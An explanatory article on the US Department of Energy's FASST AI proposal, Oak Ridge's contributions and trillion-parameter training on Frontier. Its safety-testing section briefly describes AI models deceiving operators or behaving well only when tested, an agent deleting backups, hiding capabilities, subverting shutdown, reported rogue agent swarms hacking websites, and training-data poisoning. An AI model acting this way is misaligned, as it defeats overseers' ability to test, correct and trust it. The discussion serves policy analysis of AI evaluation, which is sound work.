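# The Department of Energy's FASST initiative and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's part in it

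## What FASST proposed and where it came from

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) was a 2024 proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build a national AI programme from its laboratories' data, supercomputers and staff. The bill to authorize it never reached a full Senate vote, and after the change of administration DOE launched the Genesis Mission in its place.

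DOE is one of the US government's main scientific agencies. It owns 17 national laboratories, where some 40,000 scientists work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois do mostly open science. Others, such as Los Alamos, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The laboratories run particle accelerators, X-ray and neutron sources and several of the world's fastest supercomputers. ORNL's Frontier was the first supercomputer to reach exascale, meaning at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second.

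DOE wanted to build a set of foundation models with all this. A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne, was one of FASST's architects. In *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, he writes that foundation models could condense millions of papers, write experimental protocols for robots and propose hypotheses for people to test.

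The FASST bill was an authorization of $2.4 billion a year for five years. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme and sets how much it may spend, but DOE could not have spent any of the money until Congress passed a second law, an appropriation, to supply it. The trade publication Utility Dive mistakenly called the sum an "annual appropriation" when the bill appeared.

### From town halls to a roadmap

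The idea behind FASST predates the name by about five years. Between July and October 2019, the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories hosted four "town hall" meetings on AI for science. More than 1,300 scientists attended, from all 17 DOE laboratories, 39 companies and over 90 universities. DOE's Office of Science then asked its outside advisers on computing, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, to assess the opportunity. The committee's *Subcommittee on AI/ML, Data-intensive Science and High-Performance Computing* (2020) proposed a ten-year initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale programme.

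The subcommittee judged commercial AI tools unsuitable for laboratory work because scientific data sets are often sparse, unlabelled, mixed in type and expensive to collect. Scientists also need models that obey known physical constraints and estimate their own error, and the commercial tools of the time were too generic for that. The subcommittee proposed an initiative with four themes (applications, algorithms, software and hardware), none of them devoted solely to data or large models.

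The laboratories held a second round of workshops in 2022 and published the results in May 2023 as an Argonne National Laboratory report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. A footnote mentions that ChatGPT reached 100 million users while the report was being compiled. The new report arranged the field around six approaches: foundation models, surrogate models (fast learned substitutes for slow physics simulations), inverse design (starting from a wanted property and working back to a material that has it), the control of complex systems such as reactors and power grids, robotic laboratories, and AI for programming. It called for a "major and transformational initiative". It also acknowledged that much of the most dramatic progress was coming from industry and defence, and that companies were drawing AI talent away from the laboratories.

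In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed DOE to work with companies, universities and other agencies to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. The order also put DOE in charge, through NNSA, of reducing AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and required it to set up an office to coordinate AI across the laboratories. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies opened that December, with Helena Fu as its director. DOE had only its existing appropriations to pursue the order's aims, as Stevens pointed out to the department's computing advisers the following spring.

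Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a basic-science model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry". DOE released few details that day. About three weeks later, Stevens gave the advisers the first real numbers in what he called a "sketch of a plan". According to FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), a report from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, he estimated that the plan would need around 2,000 extra staff and enough capacity for about 200,000 researchers to use the models each day. DOE had asked Congress for $455 million for AI-related projects in fiscal year 2025, which was 53% more than it had spent in 2023 but less than a fifth of what the FASST bill would later allow each year.

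A roadmap followed on 16 July. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states the aim of building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" and sets out the assets DOE would use and a framework for organizing the work.

Basic questions about FASST's design were still open in September 2024, when the Department of Energy published its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024). The department asked the public which scientific data it should prepare first, how it should allocate supercomputer time for training large models, whether it should release its models openly, and how FASST should be organized. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information companies, replied that FASST was among the government's most significant efforts to realize the potential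 of AI. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, saw the request as DOE's recognition that it was in a new position and, as his title suggests, advised it to adapt. Comments were due on 11 November, but in December the department reopened the period until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still described FASST as a "proposed initiative".

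### The four pillars

DOE divided FASST into four "pillars": AI-ready data, computing platforms, models, and applications. Each supplies the next. DOE repeatedly cited a battery material it had developed with Microsoft that uses 70% less lithium. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* described the material as a proof of concept. Suppose a chemist wants to improve on it.

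**Data.** The chain starts with material the laboratories already have, such as X-ray and neutron experiments on related compounds, simulations of how their molecules move, and published papers. To make it AI-ready, people have to organize it, document it and in some cases label it, then tokenize it, which means cutting it into the small units a model trains on. A conductivity reading is of little use if nobody recorded the temperature or the exact composition of the sample, and a mistake at this stage passes into every model trained on the data. DOE promised the world's largest repository of high-quality AI-ready data, classified and unclassified, which partners could use to train and test models.

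Shaun Gleason, who coordinated science and security work at ORNL, said at a Senate hearing on 12 September 2024 that making data AI-ready was the most important part of FASST and the one people most underestimate (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). DOE did have one success. Fu told the senators that the department had put millions of pages of environmental reviews into AI-ready form so that developers could build tools to speed up permits. But language models handle documents best, and neutron data from dozens of different experiments would be much harder. In his notes on FASST, Lockwood followed "AI-ready" with "whatever that means". The complaint seems fair, since DOE was still asking the public what to tokenize.

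**Computing.** Training a model takes massive amounts of data and processing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at DOE* (2024). DOE owned the machines, but other scientists were already using them. Stevens estimated that building the FASST models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, Frontier and Argonne's Aurora. The second pillar was therefore mostly new construction: more energy-efficient supercomputers and faster networks and storage, designed in partnership with chip makers, as in the exascale project. Without the new machines, our chemist's model would compete with every other user for time on the existing ones. Storage could become a bottleneck too, because processors sit idle while they wait for data. The organizers of the 2022 workshops had warned that very large models would put the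 whole data system, previously a repository, "in the critical path for computation".

Stevens gave eleven examples of models that together might cover DOE's work, each needing around 100 people to develop and evaluate. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie 2025), a set of slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes each one. They include models for particle physics, biology, nuclear security and the power grid. A "knowledge integration" model would read the scientific literature, interact with users and manage exchanges among the other models. The materials and chemistry model would cover molecular dynamics, manufacturing and inverse design. Its developers would first train it broadly, then tune it for narrower jobs such as battery chemistry.

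What could go wrong at this stage is that the model gives a confident answer that is false. Stevens's slides quote researchers who had tried GPT-4 on materials chemistry and physics and found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to". For the models that would train on classified data there was a security problem as well. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst who supported FASST, told Axios that keeping all such models at DOE could give an adversary a single point of attack from which to extract secrets. (The third pillar's full name was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", and the testing of AI for dangerous capabilities came under it.)

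**Applications.** With a tuned model, the chemist could specify a conductivity, a lifetime and a maximum lithium content, and get a list of candidate compounds. Ordinary physics simulations could rule out the clearly unsuitable ones. Somebody would still have to make and measure the rest, and many would fail, because a compound that looks good in a model may be unstable or impossible to manufacture.

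To speed up that last step, DOE proposed autonomous laboratories, which combine robots, machine learning and simulation to run experiments without a person directing each one. In *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), the department promised that these laboratories would generate valuable data and so create a "virtuous cycle" of better models. In the battery case, the model picks a compound, robots mix it, instruments measure it, and the result goes into the data repository with a full record of how it was produced, ready for the next round of training. Failed experiments are as useful as successful ones here, because a model needs both and papers seldom report failures. But a badly calibrated instrument would introduce the same error in every round, and a model that chooses its own experiments may keep returning to compounds already in its training data. People therefore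 need to check the instruments independently and use some of the robots' time for experiments the model would not have picked.

### Did government have to build its own models?

Fu made the best-known case for FASST at the Senate hearing, after Senator Angus King had read out a ChatGPT poem that wrongly gave the committee a member from Texas. She told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that commercial language models learn from what people have written on the internet, while FASST would train models on scientific data "where we can trust the provenance" and which follows the laws of physics or biology. Her example was the power grid, where she said the stakes are "lights on or lights off" and operators need complete trust in the data behind any model that helps run it.

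Fu was right that provenance matters. If a grid model makes a bad forecast and the engineers know where each training record came from, they can trace the fault to a broken sensor or a mislabelled substation, which they mostly can't do with text from the open internet. But data of known origin do not make a model reliable in conditions the data never covered, such as a storm worse than any on record, and those conditions matter most to grid operators. Fu also overstated the contrast with commercial models. An overview diagram in Hoisie's slides shows the FASST models training on both scientific data sets and general text (news, history, law, journals and code repositories). Including general text makes technical sense, since a model has to understand a question before it can answer it, but the FASST models would then have shared much of their training data with the commercial ones.

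A second argument was about incentives. "The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science," Stevens told the computing advisers, according to FYI. He said the laboratories had talked to the companies, which were interested but could not afford it. Kaushik reckoned that FASST would need tens of billions of dollars over five years, and that DOE's $455 million request looked small beside private investment. It is therefore more plausible that the companies could not justify the expense, since there is little profit in cleaning up decades of neutron data. Kaushik told the senators that companies lack both the sensitive data and the near-term incentive to build tools for things like predicting landslides or finding minerals. But companies evidently will invest in science where they see a product or a customer. In the same answer, Kaushik mentioned that Nvidia, the chip company, had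 built a "digital twin" of the Earth that can run millions of simulations of extreme weather, compared with thousands using existing methods. DOE's own showcase projects were also joint work with companies, Microsoft for the battery material and BridgeBio for cancer drugs.

Staffing was a more practical difficulty. Stevens wanted 2,000 more people while the laboratories were struggling to keep the ones they had. Gleason said that he had lost few people to other countries but "a lot to industry", and Fu admitted that companies pay considerably more. Both said that the people who stay do so for the mission and the facilities, and many probably do. But to train eleven large models with 100 specialists on each, DOE would have had to recruit from the same small pool as the richest companies in the world. The workshop organizers had called for urgent action on staffing in 2023, but the public outline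 of FASST doesn't explain how DOE would have outbid those companies.

By January 2025 some people in the laboratories were already considering a different version of FASST. On the 23rd, three days after the change of administration, Hoisie presented the four pillars with yearly sums beside them, ranging from $200 million to $1 billion and totaling $2.4 billion. Later in the talk Hoisie showed the slide again with question marks in place of the sums, followed by a sketch of "FASST 2.0". Its first element was "first class access" to leading AI models for DOE scientists. The laboratories would draw up challenge problems, measure how well commercial models did on them, and use the results to decide where in the four pillars to invest. A trial was already planned for 28 February, when a thousand scientists across several laboratories were to try OpenAI's leading model on their own research problems.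 The organizers wanted to learn to what degree, "if any", such reasoning models made research more productive, and they planned to separate what a model had memorized from what it worked out.

This was a better way to settle the matter than arguing about incentives, and it probably should have come first. If a commercial model does well on a laboratory's problem, there is little reason to use 100 people and months of exascale time to build a rival. General-purpose models have improved enormously since then. By late 2026 they were doing original scientific work, most visibly in mathematics, and the 2020 subcommittee's conclusion that commercial tools fall short is no longer true in general, though it may still be true in particular fields. Mathematics suits these models because the literature is public and a computer can check a proof. Researchers have to put a new electrolyte in a cell and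 run it through charging cycles to learn whether it works, and much of the relevant data has never left the laboratories. Companies also can't train on classified weapons data without the government's permission.

The parts of FASST that have held up best are the data, the experiments and the classified models. The case for training a government model in every field of science was weaker, and the progress of commercial models has weakened it further. DOE seems to have moved some way towards this view. In December 2025, its Office of Science again asked for public input, in the *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), which, unlike the earlier request, mentions partnerships in its title.

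## How FASST would have tested AI for safety and security risks

FASST's planners meant to make AI safer by having DOE build very large models and learn how they behave. DOE would also gain staff able to evaluate companies' models, so the government would not have to rely on the companies' own safety claims. Kaushik (2023), in *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role*, told the Senate energy committee that DOE could use its own tools and models to test commercial ones, and could assess foreign models outside American regulators' authority. Lockwood (2024), who was sceptical of other parts of the FASST pitch, called AI governance "the most compelling aspect".

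Building models helps with judging them, up to a point. A team that trains its own model can leave virology papers out of the training data and measure which abilities the model loses, an experiment that someone testing a finished commercial product can't run. But the results apply to other models only if they are similar, and a DOE model that predicts crystal structures would reveal little about whether a commercial assistant misleads its users. Building models would also have been slow. The FASST bill gave DOE three years to develop them, so even if Congress had passed it in late 2024, the deadline would have fallen in late 2027.

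### The risk programme in the Senate bill

Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), the FASST bill, would have created an AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program, requiring the Secretary of Energy to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems. The Secretary would have had to consult the secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the directors of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency, but would not have needed their agreement.

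The programme's one definite product was a taxonomy of the risks relevant to DOE's work. When Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill in July 2024, it named seven risks that the taxonomy had to include. The committee's version, of November, had nine. They are the abilities of AI:

1. to generate information at a given classification level;
2. to help generate nuclear weapons information;
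3. to help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to critical infrastructure, the economy or energy;
4. to help create malware and other means of cyberattack that pose a significant national security risk;
5. to undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
6. to deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against the operator's goals;
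7. to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions;
8. to be vulnerable to data compromise by malicious cyber actors (added in committee);
9. to be vulnerable to any other emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary identifies (added in committee).

The entry on classified information is relevant even to commercial developers, who have no classified documents to train on, because under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret no matter who works it out. A model trained only on public physics papers could in principle combine them into something the government considers secret. Testing for this is difficult because only testers with a security clearance can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and they can't freely tell the company which answers were correct.

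For the weapons entries, it is hard to decide how much help from a model is too much, because even a chemistry textbook can assist someone who wants to make a poison. A useful test has to compare what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with a search engine and a library, but the bill didn't specify that baseline. The malware entry is narrower. Its example is malware that threatens the stability of national infrastructure, which excludes most ordinary computer crime.

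Deception and autonomous action need a different kind of test from weapons knowledge, which testers measure by trying to draw out the best answer the model can give. A model that deceives its operators might behave well because it is being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence that it is safe. An AI agent can also act autonomously against human intentions without deceiving anyone, for example by openly deleting a company's backups to free up disk space.

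The two entries the committee added are weaknesses rather than abilities. Gleason had given the senators an example in September, when he said an adversary can bias a model by filling public websites with false information and waiting for developers to collect it as training data. He said several laboratories, including ORNL, already had groups working on defending AI systems.

The bill also defines "alignment" as the field of safety research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". The term appears in the model-building part of the bill, which required DOE to set up research on alignment, reliability, cybersecurity and other safety topics. Another definition seems to have been a drafting mistake. The bill counts a model as a "foundation model" only if it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to the country.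 That wording matches the definition of dangerous "dual-use" models in Biden's executive order. Read literally, the definition excludes a harmless materials model, and the bill required DOE to build "best-in-class" versions of the dangerous ones.

Manchin told the September hearing that the bill would "verify the safety of new large language models". Section 4(c) falls well short of that, because it requires a taxonomy but sets no test procedure or pass mark, and it gives DOE no power to block a model or make a company hand one over. If DOE had found that a new model could help design a weapon, it could have told the company, other agencies and Congress, but it would have had to rely on them to act. Leaving out the pass mark was reasonable, because any figure that Congress wrote into law in 2024 would soon have been obsolete. The lack of guaranteed access is harder to defend, because DOE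 would have seen only the models that companies chose to share.

### Testing without FASST

NNSA was already testing AI models before the bill. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that this work began before the executive order of October 2023. NNSA red-teamed the models, meaning that its testers acted as attackers. It tested both open models, which anyone can download, and proprietary ones, which the developer keeps on its own machines. NNSA paired data scientists, who know how to get past a model's refusals and run thousands of queries, with experts on nuclear and radiological weapons, who can recognize a dangerous answer. Fu gave no results, but she said the aim was to understand how capable the models were relative to each other. DOE's request for public comment on FASST also described the testing as existing work. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers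 in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) answers a question about the department's "ongoing AI red-teaming".

Fu brought up these tests when Senator John Hoeven asked how to measure AI. The executive order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and singled out models above 10^26 operations. Hoeven objected that this is "just an input". Fu agreed that it was imperfect and said that a model's usefulness can depend more on its training data than on its size. A model well below the threshold could be dangerous if trained on the right nuclear or biological data, and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. But developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, so it works better for choosing which models to examine than for judging which are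 dangerous.

At the same hearing, Fu said that DOE was working on a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the Commerce Department to test advanced models. DOE hoped to apply what NNSA had learned to the institute's work. The two departments signed an agreement, and in November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce to test models for national security risks. DOE and ten of its laboratories joined, as did the departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Commerce led the work, and DOE's weapons experts took part without FASST money.

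The arrangement continued after the change of administration, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NNSA also kept working directly with companies. NNSA and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests. This is a good example of what DOE can add, because a company can't easily decide by itself which nuclear questions are worrying.

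By late 2026 the White House had taken a much larger role. An executive order asks companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Commerce centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

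### Energy or Commerce?

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give DOE 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI models. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

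The bill provides the access that section 4(c) lacked, and it is much more explicit about loss of control. DOE would gather data on the likelihood of "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on every test. DOE would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it yearly. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators also kept the compute threshold that Fu had called imperfect, and DOE could change it only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change.

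Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A year later the bill had not had a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for one, citing "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

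*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three more recent proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bill that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had backed in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) described the July bill as requiring independent audits. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

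| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | DOE | Developers must take part, but need not pass | Introduced September 2025; no vote by mid-September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations, under a Commerce regulator | Approval required before release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce can block them | Discussion draft |
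| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations, under a Commerce regulator | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Proposed; not law |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies.

The case for DOE rests on its thousands of people with clearances, the country's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and secure computers large enough to run a company's biggest models, all of which Commerce would find hard to copy. Kaushik argued that classified platforms would let the government evaluate AI systems built by adversaries, which no foreign company would submit for testing. Manchin argued that using DOE would save money because the country had already built the laboratories and was paying to maintain them.

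These advantages matter more for some risks than for others. Testing for the nuclear risks on the FASST list requires weapons knowledge, but that knowledge is of little use in testing for deception and no help in monitoring the "healthy labor markets" that Hawley and Blumenthal also want DOE to track. The 2024 taskforce also showed that Commerce can borrow DOE's experts without taking over the department's role in weapons.

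The main objection to having DOE test AI is that it also builds and promotes AI. The FASST bill would have put the development of "best-in-class" models and the evaluation of AI risks into a single programme under one Secretary. Managers responsible for a flagship model have an obvious reason to make the tests lenient. DOE's history gives the objection some weight. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The commission's research work passed to an agency that soon became part of DOE, and its safety work went to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DOE's laboratories also want access to the leading commercial models for research, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they would be testing.

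Hawley and Blumenthal's bill partly addresses this. It provides for outside assessors and for blind evaluations, though only "to the extent feasible", and it leaves the permanent rules to Congress. A move to Commerce would not remove the conflict of interest, because that department exists to promote American business and the Associated Press has already found White House influence over its testing centre. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor paid by the developer has some reason to be lenient.

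The agency that tests a model probably should not also decide whether to allow its release. NNSA is the right agency to test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, and no other civilian agency could easily do it. The decision about release should belong to a regulator that has no models of its own and does not depend on developers for access to theirs.

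## What Oak Ridge contributed

Neither DOE's handout on FASST nor the Senate bill mentions ORNL. The bill would have authorized a set of AI research centres, but ORNL would have had to compete with other laboratories for one. ORNL supported FASST with what it already had, mainly a very fast computer, some large research models and a centre for AI security. Shaun Gleason of ORNL also argued for the proposal before the Senate.

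Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, a 2024 magazine feature, traces the laboratory's AI work back to 1979, when a group of mathematicians and scientists began evaluating what AI could do for research. That work later produced GRAIL, a gene-finding program that researchers used in the 2001 human genome papers. The feature describes the laboratory's AI research at length but does not mention FASST.

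### Frontier and the trillion-parameter test

ORNL has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004. The last four (Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier) each ranked as the world's fastest in its time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). In 2012, Titan became the first supercomputer to use graphics processing units (GPUs) on a large scale. Engineers designed these chips to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, which training an AI model also requires.

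ORNL had planned to retire Summit, which dates from 2018, once Frontier was running, but kept it in service into late 2024. It did so partly for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing time, data and software they could not otherwise afford. This contributed to public AI research, but through a different programme from FASST.

ORNL's most relevant work for FASST was an experiment on Frontier. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, worked out how to train a language model with a trillion parameters, or weights. In training, the computer measures the error in the model's predictions and then calculates how to change every parameter to reduce it. For this it has to keep several numbers in memory for each parameter:

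| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Precise copy of the parameter | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Less precise copy for fast calculation | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Gradient (which way to change it, and how strongly) | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| **Total** | **14** | **14 terabytes** |

A Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory. (Each of the machine's 37,632 processor cards works as two GPUs, and the paper counts them separately.) The model therefore needs at least 219 GPUs just to hold these 14 terabytes of numbers. The true minimum is probably higher, because the paper's breakdown counts only one running average for each parameter, and Adam, the training method the team used, normally keeps two. A second would bring the total to 18 terabytes, or 282 GPUs. The paper's introduction gives 24 terabytes without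 explaining the difference.

The team split the model in two ways. It has 128 layers, which process text one after another, and the team put two layers on each of 64 nodes (pipeline parallelism). Each Frontier node has eight GPUs, so the team also split each layer into eight slices, one per GPU (tensor parallelism). One copy of the model therefore occupies 64 × 8 = 512 GPUs. Each GPU holds about 2 billion parameters, which take up about 27 gigabytes and leave room for the intermediate results of the calculation.

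The team stopped at eight slices because the GPUs have to combine their results after every layer, and the links between them carry up to 200 gigabytes a second in each direction inside a node but only 25 between nodes. The assembly line needs less communication, but some stations have nothing to work on at the beginning and end of each batch of text. With p stations and m pieces of text, the idle time is roughly (p − 1)/m of the working time. The team gave each copy of the model 1,600 pieces per training step, so with 64 stations the idle time was 63/1,600, or about 4%.

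Software was a separate problem because most tools for training large models were written for Nvidia chips, and Frontier uses AMD chips. The team converted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a framework that Nvidia had written and Microsoft had extended. AMD's developers helped provide compatible versions of other essential packages. No AMD or Microsoft employee co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft's part seems to have been limited to the software it had already written.

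Each GPU reached 61.2 trillion operations a second on the trillion-parameter model, 31.96% of its theoretical maximum. A model with 22 billion parameters, which needs less communication between GPUs, reached 38.38%. The team then trained up to six copies of the large model in parallel on different text, using up to 3,072 GPUs. The GPUs lost no speed as the team added more of them when each copy got its own 1,600 pieces of text. Efficiency fell to 87.05% when the copies split a fixed batch of about 8,000 pieces.

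These are good results for a first attempt on unfamiliar hardware. But Dash and colleagues ran the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps, using about 4% of Frontier, because they wanted to measure its speed, not produce a working model.

Fully training a trillion-parameter model would have been a much bigger job. The team estimated in its paper that training on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the threshold in Biden's executive order. At the speed the team measured, and with perfect scaling, training would take about ten months on all of Frontier. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's feature, Gleason estimated three to four months on the entire machine, running day and night. The two estimates agree if Gleason was assuming 6 to 8 trillion tokens.

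Perfect scaling is unlikely, though. Frontier has room for 147 copies of the model. If each took 1,600 pieces of text, a training step would cover about 235,000 pieces. The largest batch the team knew of in an openly released model was around 8,000. Very large batches can stop a model from learning properly, which the paper calls a major challenge. If the 147 copies shared 8,000 pieces instead, each would get about 54, fewer than the 64 stations on its assembly line, and by the formula above the GPUs would spend more time idle than working. The team's recipe works well on 3,072 GPUs, but ORNL would have needed a different one to use all of Frontier.

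Even on Gleason's estimate, training one such model would have kept every other user off Frontier for about three months, which fits Stevens's warning that the FASST models could use all the capacity of the existing machines. Frontier draws 21 megawatts, about as much as the city of Oak Ridge, so the training would have used between 45 and 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Researchers have since found faster methods for Frontier. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a way of dividing a model that sends less data over the slow links. Each GPU ran 70.7% faster than with an earlier communication-saving method, which was itself up to 40.5% faster than the standard one. The tests used models of 10 and 20 billion parameters on up to 384 GPUs, so the gain may not carry over to a model fifty times as large.

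Frontier, once the leading machine, ranked third in the world in June 2026 at 1.353 exaflops (the exascale mark is 1), according to TOP500 (2026), the standard ranking of supercomputers. China's LineShine was first at 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan, at NNSA's Livermore laboratory in California, was second at 1.809. The top ten did not change in the November list. The ranking measures the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need and is a poor guide to how well a machine trains AI.

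### Research models and difficult data

ORNL runs its AI research through the laboratory-wide AI Initiative, which Prasanna Balaprakash directed in 2024. The programme's aim is AI that is secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient. Its largest product is ORBIT, a climate model with over 100 billion parameters, which ORNL describes as a thousand times larger than earlier AI climate models. Another product, HydraGNN, learns from graphs, which are networks of points and links. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as the points and chemical bonds as the links. The software can handle hundreds of millions of such graphs.

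Independently of FASST, ORNL was building the kinds of model that the initiative promised. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models* reports that six projects won computing time from the National AI Research Resource pilot and from INCITE, a programme that allocates time on DOE's fastest machines. They include ORBIT, MATEY (a model of turbulence), and a model that might learn to identify cancer in pathology images. The money for staff came from the AI Initiative and from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a fund that DOE laboratories can spend on projects they choose.

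ORNL led or co-led six other projects that shared in $67 million that DOE awarded for AI research in 2024. DOE was promoting FASST at the time, but Congress had given the programme no money, and DOE paid for the awards out of its existing research budget. The awards show that DOE could fund a good deal of AI research under the authority it already had, though on a far smaller scale than the FASST bill proposed.

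Some of ORNL's projects illustrate why Gleason thought people underestimate the work of making data AI-ready. Dalton Lunga's team is training a model to observe the Earth from satellite images, three-dimensional point clouds and measurements on the ground. The instruments record at different resolutions and times. If a satellite photographs a field on Tuesday and a soil sensor reports on Friday, someone has to decide whether the two records describe the same conditions, which may depend on whether it rained on Wednesday. With millions of records, organizing the data becomes a research project in itself.

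Amir Ziabari's team faces a different problem because much of ORNL's imaging data is incomplete. Its model, DiffusiveINR, reconstructs a three-dimensional object from a limited number of images. That could make much old data useful, but the model fills the gaps with plausible guesses. If a laboratory put the reconstructions into a shared repository without marking them as reconstructions, developers would later train other models on those guesses as if they were measurements.

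ORNL's managers differed somewhat on how much a wrong answer matters. Balaprakash wanted every output to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, so that users know when not to trust a model. Georgia Tourassi, who heads computing at ORNL, was pessimistic about a related goal, understanding how models reach their answers. She had not seen "tremendous progress" and thought the field cared more about performance. Gleason was more relaxed about errors and suggested that one could think of a hallucination (a confident false answer) as an untested hypothesis.

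Gleason's idea is reasonable where results are easy to test, as with compounds that a quick simulation can reject. It does not work for climate forecasts, which nobody can check until the forecast period arrives, or for literature reviews that may contain false citations. Balaprakash's error estimates are essential for those uses.

### CAISER

ORNL set up its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023, with Edmon Begoli as founding director. The centre studies the vulnerabilities of AI systems and the national security risks they create, according to the laboratory's *ORNL supports executive order for safe, secure and trustworthy AI*. It also develops ways to test commercial AI products and explains the risks to policymakers and the public. Its first partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate.

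FASST did not pay for any of this, and CAISER opened the year before DOE announced the proposal. The laboratory's accounts of the centre don't describe it as part of FASST. But the centre's work overlaps with the risk programme in the Senate bill, particularly the entry on data compromise. NNSA's testers examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while CAISER mainly studies how someone could attack or deceive an AI system that other people rely on.

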